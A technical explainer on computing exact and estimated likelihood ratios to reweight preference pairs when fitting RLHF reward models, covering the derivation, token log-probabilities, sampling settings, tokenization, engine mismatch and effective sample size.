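# Exact and estimated likelihood ratios for reweighting preference data

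## Why preference pairs are reweighted, and by what ratio

Companies that build chatbots train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers. After that it usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it writes responses, a second model called the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model replaces human judges, who could not grade the many thousands of responses this training requires. It learns to score from comparisons that people or other models made beforehand.

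Those comparisons concern text from an earlier source, and the language model in training soon writes differently. Collecting new comparisons takes time and money, and importance weighting is a cheaper alternative. The developer keeps the old comparisons but gives each one more or less weight in fitting the reward model, depending on the ratio of the current language model's probability of producing the text to the original source's probability. Sometimes the developer can compute this ratio exactly, and sometimes only estimate it.

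### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. For example, the prompt might ask for a summary of a forum post, and the judge might prefer a summary that includes the poster's question to one that omits it. The judge doesn't record scores, so the reward model has to supply scores R(x, y) that would account for the choices.

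The usual bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y1 to y2 equal to the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(R(x, y1) − R(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Some versions divide the difference by a noise scale, and a larger scale moves the probability closer to one half.

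Write y⁺ for the response the judge preferred and y⁻ for the other. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice:

ℓ = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the average loss ℓ over all the pairs.

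People's preferences need not follow this formula. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides, reviews the axioms that would justify representing preferences as a single number and concludes that essentially none hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complex questions. This misfit matters because the formula's best fit to the judges' preferences depends on which responses they saw.

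### What changes when the language model changes

The generating model, μ, produced the recorded responses, and the current model, π, is the language model being trained. In the simplest setup, the two start out identical because the developer samples the pairs from the same model that RLHF then trains. The usual measure of how far π has moved from μ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log μ(y|x) over responses sampled from π. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, so at a divergence of 10 nats, a response from π is typically about 22,000 times as likely under π as under μ.

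Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models behave as reinforcement learning moves a language model away from its initial version. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs, then fitted smaller reward models to the labels. During reinforcement learning against a small model, the divergence from the initial language model rose steadily. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization.

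A reward model fitted to few comparisons also contains noise that does not come from drift, and training against the model selects for that noise even among familiar responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the greatest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the divergence that the data can usefully support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. This limit applies however one fits the reward model, so within the paper's setup, reweighting the same pairs cannot raise it. Reweighting can, however, keep the reward model from using its limited accuracy on responses that π no longer produces.

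Drift does not always do harm, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The run was short and used questions with checkable answers, which is an easier setting than open-ended chat. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward model must be wrong wherever π has moved.

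*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) explains much of the damage where it occurs. It proves that if the Bradley–Terry formula cannot reproduce the judges' preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the model that wrote the pairs, even with unlimited data. This is because the fit only has to match each response's average win rate against random responses from that model.

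Suppose judges compare three responses to one prompt, and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability two thirds. If the source produces all three equally often, each wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same reward. If the source produces A half the time and the others a quarter each, C wins 54% of its comparisons and gets the highest reward, because it usually beats A. If the source instead produces B half the time, A gets the highest reward and C the lowest. The order of A and C reverses between these last two cases, even though the judges' preferences are the same.

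A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true preferences everywhere. A well-specified model would need no weights in the limit of ample data, a result from Shimodaira (2000) that *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that reward models are normally misspecified and treats overoptimization as a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of a prediction problem's inputs changes while the rule linking input to output stays the same. Here the input is a prompt with two responses, and the output is the judge's label. Reinforcement learning changes which responses appear but not how a judge would label any given pair.

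### Deriving the weight

A developer can also respond without reweighting the old pairs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current model's responses during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model to grade new responses from π against its own estimate of the average reward for the prompt, then trains it on the clear cases. Both methods need new text from π, while importance weighting needs no new text or labels.

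The goal is the loss that the reward model would have if π had written the pairs. Let c stand for the judge's choice. When π writes both responses, a particular pair with a particular choice turns up with probability

P(x) · π(y1|x) · π(y2|x) · P(c | x, y1, y2)

and when μ writes them the same pair turns up with probability

P(x) · μ(y1|x) · μ(y2|x) · P(c | x, y1, y2)

The average loss under π is a sum over all possible pairs, each loss multiplied by the first probability. Multiplying and dividing every term by the second probability changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average under μ, which the recorded pairs can estimate. Each loss now carries the first probability divided by the second. The prompt's probability P(x) appears above and below and cancels, and so does the judge's P(c | x, y1, y2). What remains is the importance weight of the pair:

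w = π(y1|x) π(y2|x) / (μ(y1|x) μ(y2|x))

The weighted reward-model loss over N recorded pairs is then

L = (1/N) · Σ w · ℓ

As the number of pairs grows, minimising the reweighted loss leads to the reward model that best fits π's pairs, provided the weights are bounded. Ackermann and colleagues prove this with an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight, so a few very large weights can cancel the benefit of having many pairs. They also found that their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), beat standard RLHF in summarisation and chat.

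The cancellations rest on assumptions, some of which are easily violated. P(x) cancels only if the prompts that matter for π have the same distribution as the prompts in the data; otherwise a ratio of prompt probabilities stays in the weight. The judge's term cancels only if the choice depends on the text alone, and not on who wrote it or when. If tastes have drifted since the labelling, as the RLHF Book slides warn they do, these weights cannot correct for it, because they change how much a label counts without changing the label itself. Cancelling the judge's term does not require the Bradley–Terry formula, so the judge's probabilities can take any values, including ones that give circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

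The products π(y1|x) π(y2|x) and μ(y1|x) μ(y2|x) assume that each model writes the two responses independently. If y1 and y2 came from different models, the denominator is the product of each response's probability under the model that wrote it. If a person produced y2 by editing y1, the denominator is the joint probability of the two responses, which is not the product of their separate probabilities.

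The support of μ, meaning the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability, must also include every response that π can produce. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios for sequences of all kinds, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single step which π can take and μ cannot makes the ratio for the whole sequence undefined. Language models that sample from their full output distribution satisfy the condition in theory, since they give every token some probability, however small.

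### One pair worked through

Language models report log-probabilities, which turn the products into sums. Suppose the four values for a pair, in nats, are these:

| | log-probability under π | log-probability under μ | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | −42.0 | −44.5 | +2.5 |
| y2 | −55.5 | −54.0 | −1.5 |

The differences add up to 1.0, so w = e^1.0, or about 2.72, and the pair counts as much as 2.72 ordinary pairs. The current model is 12 times as likely as the generating model to write y1, but less than a quarter as likely to write y2. If the reward model scores y1 at 1.2 and y2 at 0.7, and the judge preferred y1, the unweighted loss is 0.47 and the weighted loss is 1.29.

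The weight does not depend on the label, so it would be the same if the judge had preferred y2. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the value −44.5 were off by one nat, or about 2%, the weight would be wrong by a factor of 2.72.

### What is known of the generating model

The numerator of the ratio is always available because π is the model in training, and the developer can score the recorded responses with it in one pass over the text. The denominator is harder to get because it depends on μ, which may be an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a competitor's model behind a paid interface, a crowd of human writers, or an unrecorded mixture of these. How the developer obtains it therefore depends on what they know about μ.

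*WPO* (2024) uses something close to the numerator alone to weight pairs in DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. WPO weights each pair by the current model's probability of the responses, adjusted for their length. Ackermann and colleagues show that weighting by π alone is a correct off-policy correction only if μ gives every response the same probability, which no ordinary language model does. If it did, the denominator would be a constant and have no effect on the fit.

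A second pair with short responses illustrates how much this can matter. Its responses have log-probabilities of −10 and −12 under π and −9 and −11.5 under μ, so its correct weight is e^(−1.5), or 0.22, a twelfth of the first pair's. If the numerator alone were used, the second pair would outweigh the first by a factor of e^75.5, because short texts are more probable than long ones. Adjusting for length removes most of this distortion but still provides no information about μ.

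There are three ways to get the full ratio. One is to compute it exactly from the log-probabilities that both models assign to the recorded tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for single responses when fine-tuning on example answers. It divides the trained model's probability for each token by the data-generating model's, then multiplies these ratios to get the response's weight. The weight of a preference pair is the product of its two responses' weights. Computing the exact ratio requires either the data-generating model μ or a stored record of its log-probabilities, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

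A classifier can estimate the ratio from samples of μ's text, without μ's probabilities. The developer trains it to distinguish responses by π from responses by μ, using equal numbers of each. For a response y, a perfect classifier would output the probability that π wrote it, p = π(y|x) / (π(y|x) + μ(y|x)), so p / (1 − p) would equal π(y|x) / μ(y|x). Real classifiers only approximate this. Estimated ratios are also used outside language models: *Beyond IPS* (2026) trains a reward model using density ratios estimated from data, for advertising systems that never logged the probabilities behind their past choices.

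The remaining option is to put a proxy model in the denominator. The proxy is another language model whose log-probabilities the developer can compute and which, one hopes, writes much as μ did. It is often made by fine-tuning a language model on the recorded responses. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of automated replies to customer reviews, describes such a fine-tuned model as one way to estimate the unknown source. The ratio is then calculated in the same way as an exact one and looks just as precise, but any error in the proxy's estimate of μ's log-probabilities carries over directly into the weight.

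## Computing the exact ratio from token log-probabilities

A developer who can run both models gets the log-probability of a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens already written. The importance weight of a pair therefore follows from

log w = Σ [log π(y1ₜ) − log μ(y1ₜ)] + Σ [log π(y2ₜ) − log μ(y2ₜ)]

where y1ₜ is token number t of the first response and each sum runs over all the tokens of one response. The computation has five steps.

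1. Recover the token ids of each response, meaning the numbers that stand for its word fragments in the model's vocabulary.
2. Rebuild the prompt in the form the model received, including any system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and the markers between the turns of a conversation. If π and μ use different templates, each gets its own.
3. Run each model once over the prompt and the response. The output at each position is a distribution over the next token, so the probability of a token sits in the output one position earlier.
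4. Read off the log-probability of every response token, including the end-of-text token with which the model stops. Leave out the prompt and any padding.
5. Subtract μ's values from π's, add up the differences over both responses, and exponentiate the total.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the recorded response is "Not yet." and the two models give its tokens these log-probabilities:

| Token | under π | under μ | difference |
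|---|---|---|---|
| Not | −1.20 | −1.60 | +0.40 |
| yet | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| . | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| end of text | −0.05 | −0.90 | +0.85 |
| total | −1.70 | −2.95 | +1.25 |

The end-of-text token contributes 0.85 of the 1.25 nats. The generating model had a 41% chance of stopping there and the current model has a 95% chance, so training has made π more likely to give short answers. A script that drops this token computes a ratio of 1.49 for the response instead of 3.49.

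The exponential has to come last. A 500-token response may have a log-probability of −400, and e^−400 is far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so a script that exponentiates first ends up dividing zero by zero. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio in reinforcement learning and also stays in logarithms until the final step. The sum needs 32-bit numbers even if the model runs in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even integers, so a total of −401 would come out as −400 or −402. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), a guide to the open-source training library verl, also describes limiting every weight to between e^−20 and e^20. This prevents overflow, but a pair with a weight of e^20, or about 500 million, would still dominate all the others.

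The computation is fast because scoring a finished response takes one forward pass, while generating one takes a pass for each token. Computing the weights for Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 pairs took about 10 minutes on eight A100 GPUs with a 1-billion-parameter model. Training the reward model took 42 minutes, and each stage of reinforcement learning took 169 minutes. They retrained the reward model with fresh weights twice, which brought the total to 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard RLHF.

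The ratio is exact only if the summed log-probabilities come from the distributions the models actually sample from. Small errors matter because they multiply across tokens. In an example from Li (2025), *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, an average ratio of 1.1 per token becomes 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. A 10% error in every token's probability would grow just as fast.

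### Sampling temperature

Before drawing a token, the software that runs a language model usually adjusts the model's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, their probabilities at 0.7 are 0.571, 0.275 and 0.154, and the log-probability of the top token rises by 0.132 nats. A response made of fifty such top tokens is about 750 times as likely at 0.7 as at 1, although the model's parameters are the same. Most responses have much less extreme ratios. Over fifty tokens drawn at temperature 1 from these three options, the log of the ratio averages −0.6 nats with a standard deviation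 of about 1.1, because less likely tokens offset the likely ones. The ratio for one response is still often a factor of two or three away from 1, and a preference pair has two responses.

Ackermann and colleagues sampled their preference pairs at temperature 1.0, but sampled π's responses during reinforcement learning at 0.7. The reward model has to score the responses sampled at 0.7, so the exact weight needs π at 0.7 in the numerator and μ at 1.0 in the denominator. These weights differ from 1 even before reinforcement learning starts, when the two models have identical parameters. The paper's formula doesn't give a temperature for π. A script that scored both models at 1.0 would compute a valid ratio, but for responses sampled from π at 1.0 instead of 0.7. The choice of temperature can hardly have affected their results, because they compressed the weights so strongly that even a factor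 of 750 would have shrunk to less than 1.01.

They used a third temperature, 0.01, to evaluate the finished models. At that temperature a model almost always picks its most likely token, so it gives roughly the same response to a prompt every time. Weights computed for that temperature would be close to zero for nearly every recorded pair. The numerator should therefore describe how π samples during training, when the reward model is used.

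Converting a token's log-probability to another temperature requires the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at that position, because the normalizing sum includes all of them. A developer who can run the model has these, but one who saved only the log-probability of each sampled token cannot convert it later, so the saved value must already include the temperature used in sampling. Inference engines do not always report it that way. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists this among the causes of wrong ratios and recommends having the sampler report the distribution from which it drew the token.

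### Top-p and top-k sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both discard the other tokens and scale up the probabilities of those that remain.

With the same three tokens, top-p sampling at 0.8 discards the third and raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, which adds 0.223 nats to each of their log-probabilities. Suppose μ sampled this way and the developer scores its responses with the untruncated probabilities. The log-denominator is then too small by 0.223 nats per token, so the ratio for a fifty-token response is too large by a factor of about 70,000. Because this error grows with length, long responses get too much weight in the fit, whereas an error factor shared by all pairs would have no effect.

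Truncation also removes responses from μ's support. The model's own distribution gives every token some probability, but top-p and top-k sampling set the probabilities of discarded tokens to zero. This problem is not visible in the computation, because every recorded pair still has a finite weight. The responses that μ could not generate are missing from the data, and reweighting the recorded pairs cannot show how judges would compare them.

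If π truncates and μ does not, the ratio is still defined, but most weights may be zero. Suppose μ has a 5% chance at each step of sampling a token that π's truncation excludes. Then about 8% of μ's fifty-token responses contain no such token, and fewer than 1% of pairs have nonzero weight.

Recomputing a truncated distribution can also introduce a small rounding difference that pushes a token across the cutoff. A token sampled from μ may then get a probability of zero, which makes the weight infinite. Using the log-probabilities saved at generation avoids this in the denominator.

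### Hidden prompts and cut-off responses

The probability of a response depends on all the text before it, but a dataset may keep only the user's question from that text. Suppose the operator of μ had added a hidden instruction to answer in at most three sentences. μ might stop after the third sentence with probability 0.9 with the instruction and 0.1 without it. Scoring the response without the instruction then makes the log-denominator too small by 2.2 nats at that token. Other tokens add to the error, on average in the same direction, because the instruction made the recorded responses more likely.

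Chat templates can cause smaller errors of the same kind. A template is the fixed pattern of special tokens and line breaks that joins the turns of a conversation into one text. An extra line break changes the input, and some templates insert the current date, so a prompt rebuilt a year later differs from the one μ received. The only safe record is the complete list of token ids that went into the model, including those of the prompt.

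Most systems also cut off a response at a maximum length, and a response that reaches the limit has no end-of-text token. The sum should cover only the tokens the model generated. If the developer's script appends an end-of-text token in mid-sentence, the sum includes a token the model did not generate. Both models give that token a tiny probability there, but their log-probabilities for it can easily differ by several nats, which distorts the ratio. The opposite mistake is to drop the end-of-text token of a finished response, as in the "Not yet." example. Since the text alone doesn't always show which case applies, the dataset should record why each response ended.

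The two models also need the same length limit. Ackermann and colleagues kept the outputs in their chatbot data to at most 106 tokens. If π had this limit and μ had written a 300-token response, that response would have probability zero under π. If μ had stopped at 106 tokens and π could write 300, the weight would be correct only for the first 106 tokens, and the judges would have compared truncated versions of responses that π can write in full.

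### Text stored as strings

Many datasets store responses as plain text, so the developer has to split them into tokens again. The same characters can correspond to several token sequences. Suppose μ generated "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.5. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may turn the stored word into a single token, which has a log-probability of −1.2 under μ. The log of the denominator then changes from −3.5 to −1.2, which makes the denominator about 10 times larger. Trimming a trailing space or replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones can have the same effect.

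The full probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of every way of splitting it into tokens, which here is e^−3.5 + e^−1.2, or about 0.33. A long response has far too many splits to compute this sum, but the developer can compute the weight without it by scoring, under both models, the token ids that μ drew. The resulting ratio may be too high for one split and too low for another, but its average over the splits that μ would use equals the ratio for the text itself, so the weighted loss is right on average. This works only with the original ids, so Li and colleagues have the sampler pass token ids to the training code and do not decode and retokenize the text.

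This solution is unavailable when π and μ use different tokenizers. A developer whose preference data came from another company's model usually cannot feed that model's token ids to π, and has to retokenize the text. This means comparing the probability of one split under π with the probability of a different split under μ. Because the tokens don't line up, the developer can subtract only the total log-probabilities of whole responses, and the difference is not exactly the log-ratio of the texts. The error is probably small for ordinary prose, because models learn from text in its standard split and mostly reproduce it. It is likely to be larger for code, unusual spacing and rare names.

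### Inference engines and training code

Responses usually come from a fast inference engine, such as the open-source program vLLM, while training code runs the same model with different routines. The two should compute the same log-probabilities, but computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes the disagreement to different summation orders in the model's attention layers, engines that store intermediate results in 8-bit formats, and operations that one program merges and another runs separately.

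*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with training code on identical parameters. In a sentence written by Qwen3-8B, most token probabilities matched closely, but at one position the two programs disagreed about which token was most likely. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap for a single token in a batch was close to 1 nat. The same engine may also give different results for the same input, because the number of requests it handles at once can change the order of summation.

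Precision makes a large difference. Li and colleagues found a gap of about 0.02 nats per token when small Qwen3 models sampled in FP8, an 8-bit format, and less than 0.001 when they sampled in BF16. With FP8 the gap reached 8.9 nats over long responses, a factor of about 7,300. The gaps accumulate because they tend to go in one direction. An engine draws too often the tokens whose probability it overestimates, so on average the training code gives the drawn tokens a lower probability than the engine did. With a constant gap per token, a pair's weight would be wrong by these factors:

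| Tokens in the pair | 0.001 nats per token | 0.02 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 490 million |

For chat replies of about a hundred tokens sampled in BF16, numerical error is minor compared with the error from a wrong temperature or a missing system prompt. But for long chains of reasoning sampled in FP8, it could exceed the real difference between π and μ.

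Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are more exposed, since a rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement on a token by ε, the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give it (the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p))). On an ordinary model ε stayed tightly around zero, but on a mixture-of-experts model it was occasionally very large. They show that the ratio between the training code's probability p and the engine's probability q is

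p / q = 1 + (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

If ε is 0.5, the ratio is 1.52 for a token with p = 0.2 but only 1.006 for one with p = 0.99. The damage is therefore greatest for tokens the model is uncertain about.

The denominator should be the probability with which the engine sampled the token, and the most reliable source is the value the engine computed at that time. Yu and colleagues require this recorded value for their correction. Li says a common mistake in reinforcement learning code is to treat the probabilities recomputed by the training code as the sampler's.

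The numerator should be computed with the same care, because π's new responses also come from an engine. Ideally the developer scores the old responses with the engine, precision and temperature that π uses to generate. If that isn't possible, computing both log-probabilities in the training code may be better than combining a recorded denominator with a recomputed numerator. The engine's errors on two closely related models should partly cancel in the subtraction, but they remain in full in the mixed calculation. Li and colleagues found some support for this, as the engine's share of the gap stayed about constant while training changed the model, but they did not test it on preference weights.

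Their work and the other measurements come from reinforcement learning, where the ratio corrects the updates to the language model. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, runs with recomputed denominators eventually collapsed and runs with recorded ones got worse, while an engine that matched the training code bit for bit kept training stable. These collapses do not carry over directly to reward models, because fitting a reward model does not update the model that writes the text. But reward models are more vulnerable to the 8.9-nat offset. Li and colleagues found that it did little harm to methods that correct each token separately, whereas a preference weight multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in both responses, so it includes the whole offset.

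Averages can hide the problem: in the runs with recomputed denominators, the average divergence between the old and updated models looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A better test for a weighting script is to load one checkpoint as both π and μ, at the same temperature, and compare the recorded and recomputed log-probabilities for each of a few hundred responses. Every ratio should be near 1. Small departures are normal. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can be unequal even when a model trains on its own fresh samples, partly because the sampler and the training code differ. A ratio of 50 on a short response suggests a wrong template, tokenization or temperature.

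### Access to log-probabilities

A developer who has μ's parameters can usually compute the denominator long after sampling, but some training systems update the model while it is still generating a response. In the system Huang and colleagues work with, the beginning and end of one response can come from different versions of the model. No single checkpoint then gives the right denominator, so the developer needs the log-probabilities recorded as each token was sampled.

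Without the parameters, the developer depends on what the provider's interface returns at generation time. Thinking Machines offers a commercial training interface that records the sampler's log-probabilities for use as the denominator of an importance weight. General chat interfaces are less dependable. In 2025, OpenAI's could return the log-probabilities of sampled tokens for models that answered without a reasoning stage, while Anthropic's returned none. Providers change these options between model releases and retire old models, so a developer who doesn't save the log-probabilities at generation time may be unable to get them later.

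A reasoning model writes a long working text before its answer, so the probability of the answer given the prompt is an average over all the working texts it might have written. The log-probabilities returned with the answer are conditional on the one it wrote. If the developer has that text and π reasons in the same format, the weight can cover the working text and the answer together, and the weighted loss is again right on average. If the provider hides the working text, the developer cannot compute an exact weight, even with a log-probability for every visible token.

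## How much exact ratios vary, and what was used in practice

Exact ratios make the weighted loss correct on average over many possible datasets, but in the one dataset a developer has, a few pairs may have almost all the weight. How concentrated the weight becomes depends mainly on how long the responses are and how far π has moved from μ.

### Growth with length

The weight of a pair is a product of token ratios r = π(token) / μ(token), one for every token in the two responses. At any position, r averages 1 over tokens drawn from μ. The average of r² is larger than 1 unless the two models agree, and it equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between their distributions over the next token:

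χ² = Σ (π(a) − μ(a))² / μ(a), summed over all tokens a

If the ratios at different positions are independent and share the same χ², the average of their product is the product of their averages. For a pair with T tokens in total, this gives

average of w² = (1 + χ²)^T

The average of w stays at 1, so the growth in the average of w² is all growth in the variance of w. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each position, and μ gives each a probability of 0.5 while π gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Then χ² is 0.01 per token, and the average of w² over 200 tokens is 7.3. If π gives them 0.6 and 0.4, χ² is 0.04 per token and the average is about 2,550.

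Chen and colleagues point out that the tail of the one-step ratio matters more than its mean. Suppose training raises the probability of a stock phrase's first token from 0.001 to 0.02 and hardly changes anything else. That position alone has a χ² of 0.36 and increases the average of w² as much as 31 positions where two equally likely tokens move to 0.55 and 0.45.

Real token ratios are not independent, because the opening of a response affects everything after it. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result that doesn't need independence: the ratio for a whole response has more variance than the ratio for its opening, provided the models differ somewhere in the rest. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the log-ratio grew with the square root of the number of tokens, as it would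 if the token ratios were independent. Their data came from a slightly older version of the same model, so the square-root growth probably carries over to preference data better than the size of the standard deviation.

Some methods avoid the growth by never weighting a long text all at once. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from a language model by weighting partial responses token by token, duplicating those with large weights and dropping those with small ones. This works only while the text is being written, so it can't be applied to the finished responses in a preference pair, which a judge has compared as wholes.

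### Effective sample size

The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, use it to track how stale their training data are. Expressed as a share of the N recorded pairs, it is

share = (Σ w)² / (N · Σ w²)

Equal weights give a share of 100%. The two pairs worked through earlier, weighted 2.72 and 0.22, have an effective size of 1.16 pairs out of 2, or 58%. In a large dataset the share approaches 1 divided by the average of w², so it is about 14% in the first two-token example and 0.04% in the second.

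A normal distribution gives a simple formula for the share. The log of the weight is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normal, with some variance σ². Its mean has to be −σ²/2, because w averages e^(mean + σ²/2) and that average must be 1. The average of w² is then e^(σ²), and the share is e^(−σ²). If the token log-ratios are independent, σ² is the number of tokens times the variance per token. For pairs of 200 tokens, and a dataset the size of Ackermann and colleagues', this gives:

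| Standard deviation per token | σ² | share | effective pairs out of 278,496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 61% | 169,000 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 13.5% | 37,700 |
| 0.15 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 3,100 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.03% | 93 |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, π typically makes a token only about 20% more or less likely than μ does. But in the last row, half of the total weight falls on about 650 pairs, and the median pair has a weight of 0.018.

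An effective sample size measured on real pairs can also be too high. In the last row, the average of w² depends mostly on pairs with a log-weight near 12, and fewer than one pair in 100 million reaches that value. A set of 278,496 pairs almost certainly contains none, so the measured effective sample size would typically be several hundred pairs instead of 93.

The same formula relates the share to the KL divergence that RLHF systems usually log. Under the normal approximation, the divergence for a pair is σ²/2, and each response contributes half of it. The last row therefore corresponds to only 2 nats per response. At 10 nats per response, σ² is 40, and a few pairs would have nearly all the weight in any dataset a developer could afford. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their runs on a divergence axis that extends to 80.

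Capping the weights recovers some of the data. Piché and colleagues cap theirs at 5. The same cap in the last row of the table would raise the share from 0.03% to about 11%, but it would remove about two thirds of the total weight. That weight would come from the pairs that most resemble π's writing, which typically have a weight of about 55 there. Even with this cap, Piché and colleagues' training became slower and unstable when they generated the responses for 32 updates at once, so that the later updates used text from an outdated model. With 64 updates, it diverged.

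### Ratios from policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning on language models has the same variance problem, and researchers have found ratios that vary less by using the structure of the policy gradient, the update that makes well-rewarded responses more probable. It is a sum with one term per token, and each term multiplies the token's advantage (how much better it turned out than expected) by the gradient of its log-probability.

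If the advantage of token t depends only on the text up to t, its term doesn't need the ratios of later tokens. Those ratios average 1 whatever came before, so including them only adds noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the text up to t is enough to make the term correct on average. Many systems use only the ratio of token t, which has even less variance but ignores that π would have reached that point with a different probability.

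Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the error of that shortcut by a factor e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute token log-ratios. For a 100-token response whose token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, D is about 8 and the factor is about 3,000. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound is only informative when π is very close to μ.

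Neither the ratio of a response's first t tokens nor the ratio of a single token can simply replace the weight of a preference pair. The reward model's loss depends on two complete responses and doesn't split into terms that each need only the opening of a response. Even if the reward were a sum of token scores, the loss wouldn't split, because the logistic function is applied to all the scores together. Weighting a pair by the ratio of its first t tokens would fit the reward model to hypothetical responses in which π writes the first t tokens and μ writes the rest. With the ratio of a single token, π would write only that token and μ would write everything else.

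Zhang and colleagues' own experiments have this problem. They give every token the reward of the complete response, so the advantage depends on later tokens and their proof no longer applies exactly. Their method still solved more competition problems than the usual alternatives. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 51.4%, against 47.7% for the next best. An approximate ratio can therefore be good enough for updating a model that stays close to its own data. This is weak evidence that one would also be good enough for reward modelling, where μ may be thousands of updates old.

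Direct preference methods have the same difficulty, since the DPO loss also compares complete responses. Their performance can also deteriorate as training continues, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies importance sampling to them.

Another shortcut takes the geometric mean of the token ratios by raising a response's ratio to the power 1/T, where T is its length in tokens. Shen and colleagues object that this gives the same weight to texts whose true weights are very different. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token, a 50-token response has a true ratio of about 12 and a 200-token response one of about 22,000, but both have a geometric mean of 1.05. In their reinforcement learning runs, this normalization made longer responses dominate the updates until training collapsed.

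### The weights in OCRM

Ackermann and colleagues' OCRM is a direct test of exact ratios on preference pairs, because they sampled the pairs themselves and had μ's probabilities. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, both to label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred and to evaluate the trained models. Their main measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beats a reference response from the dataset.

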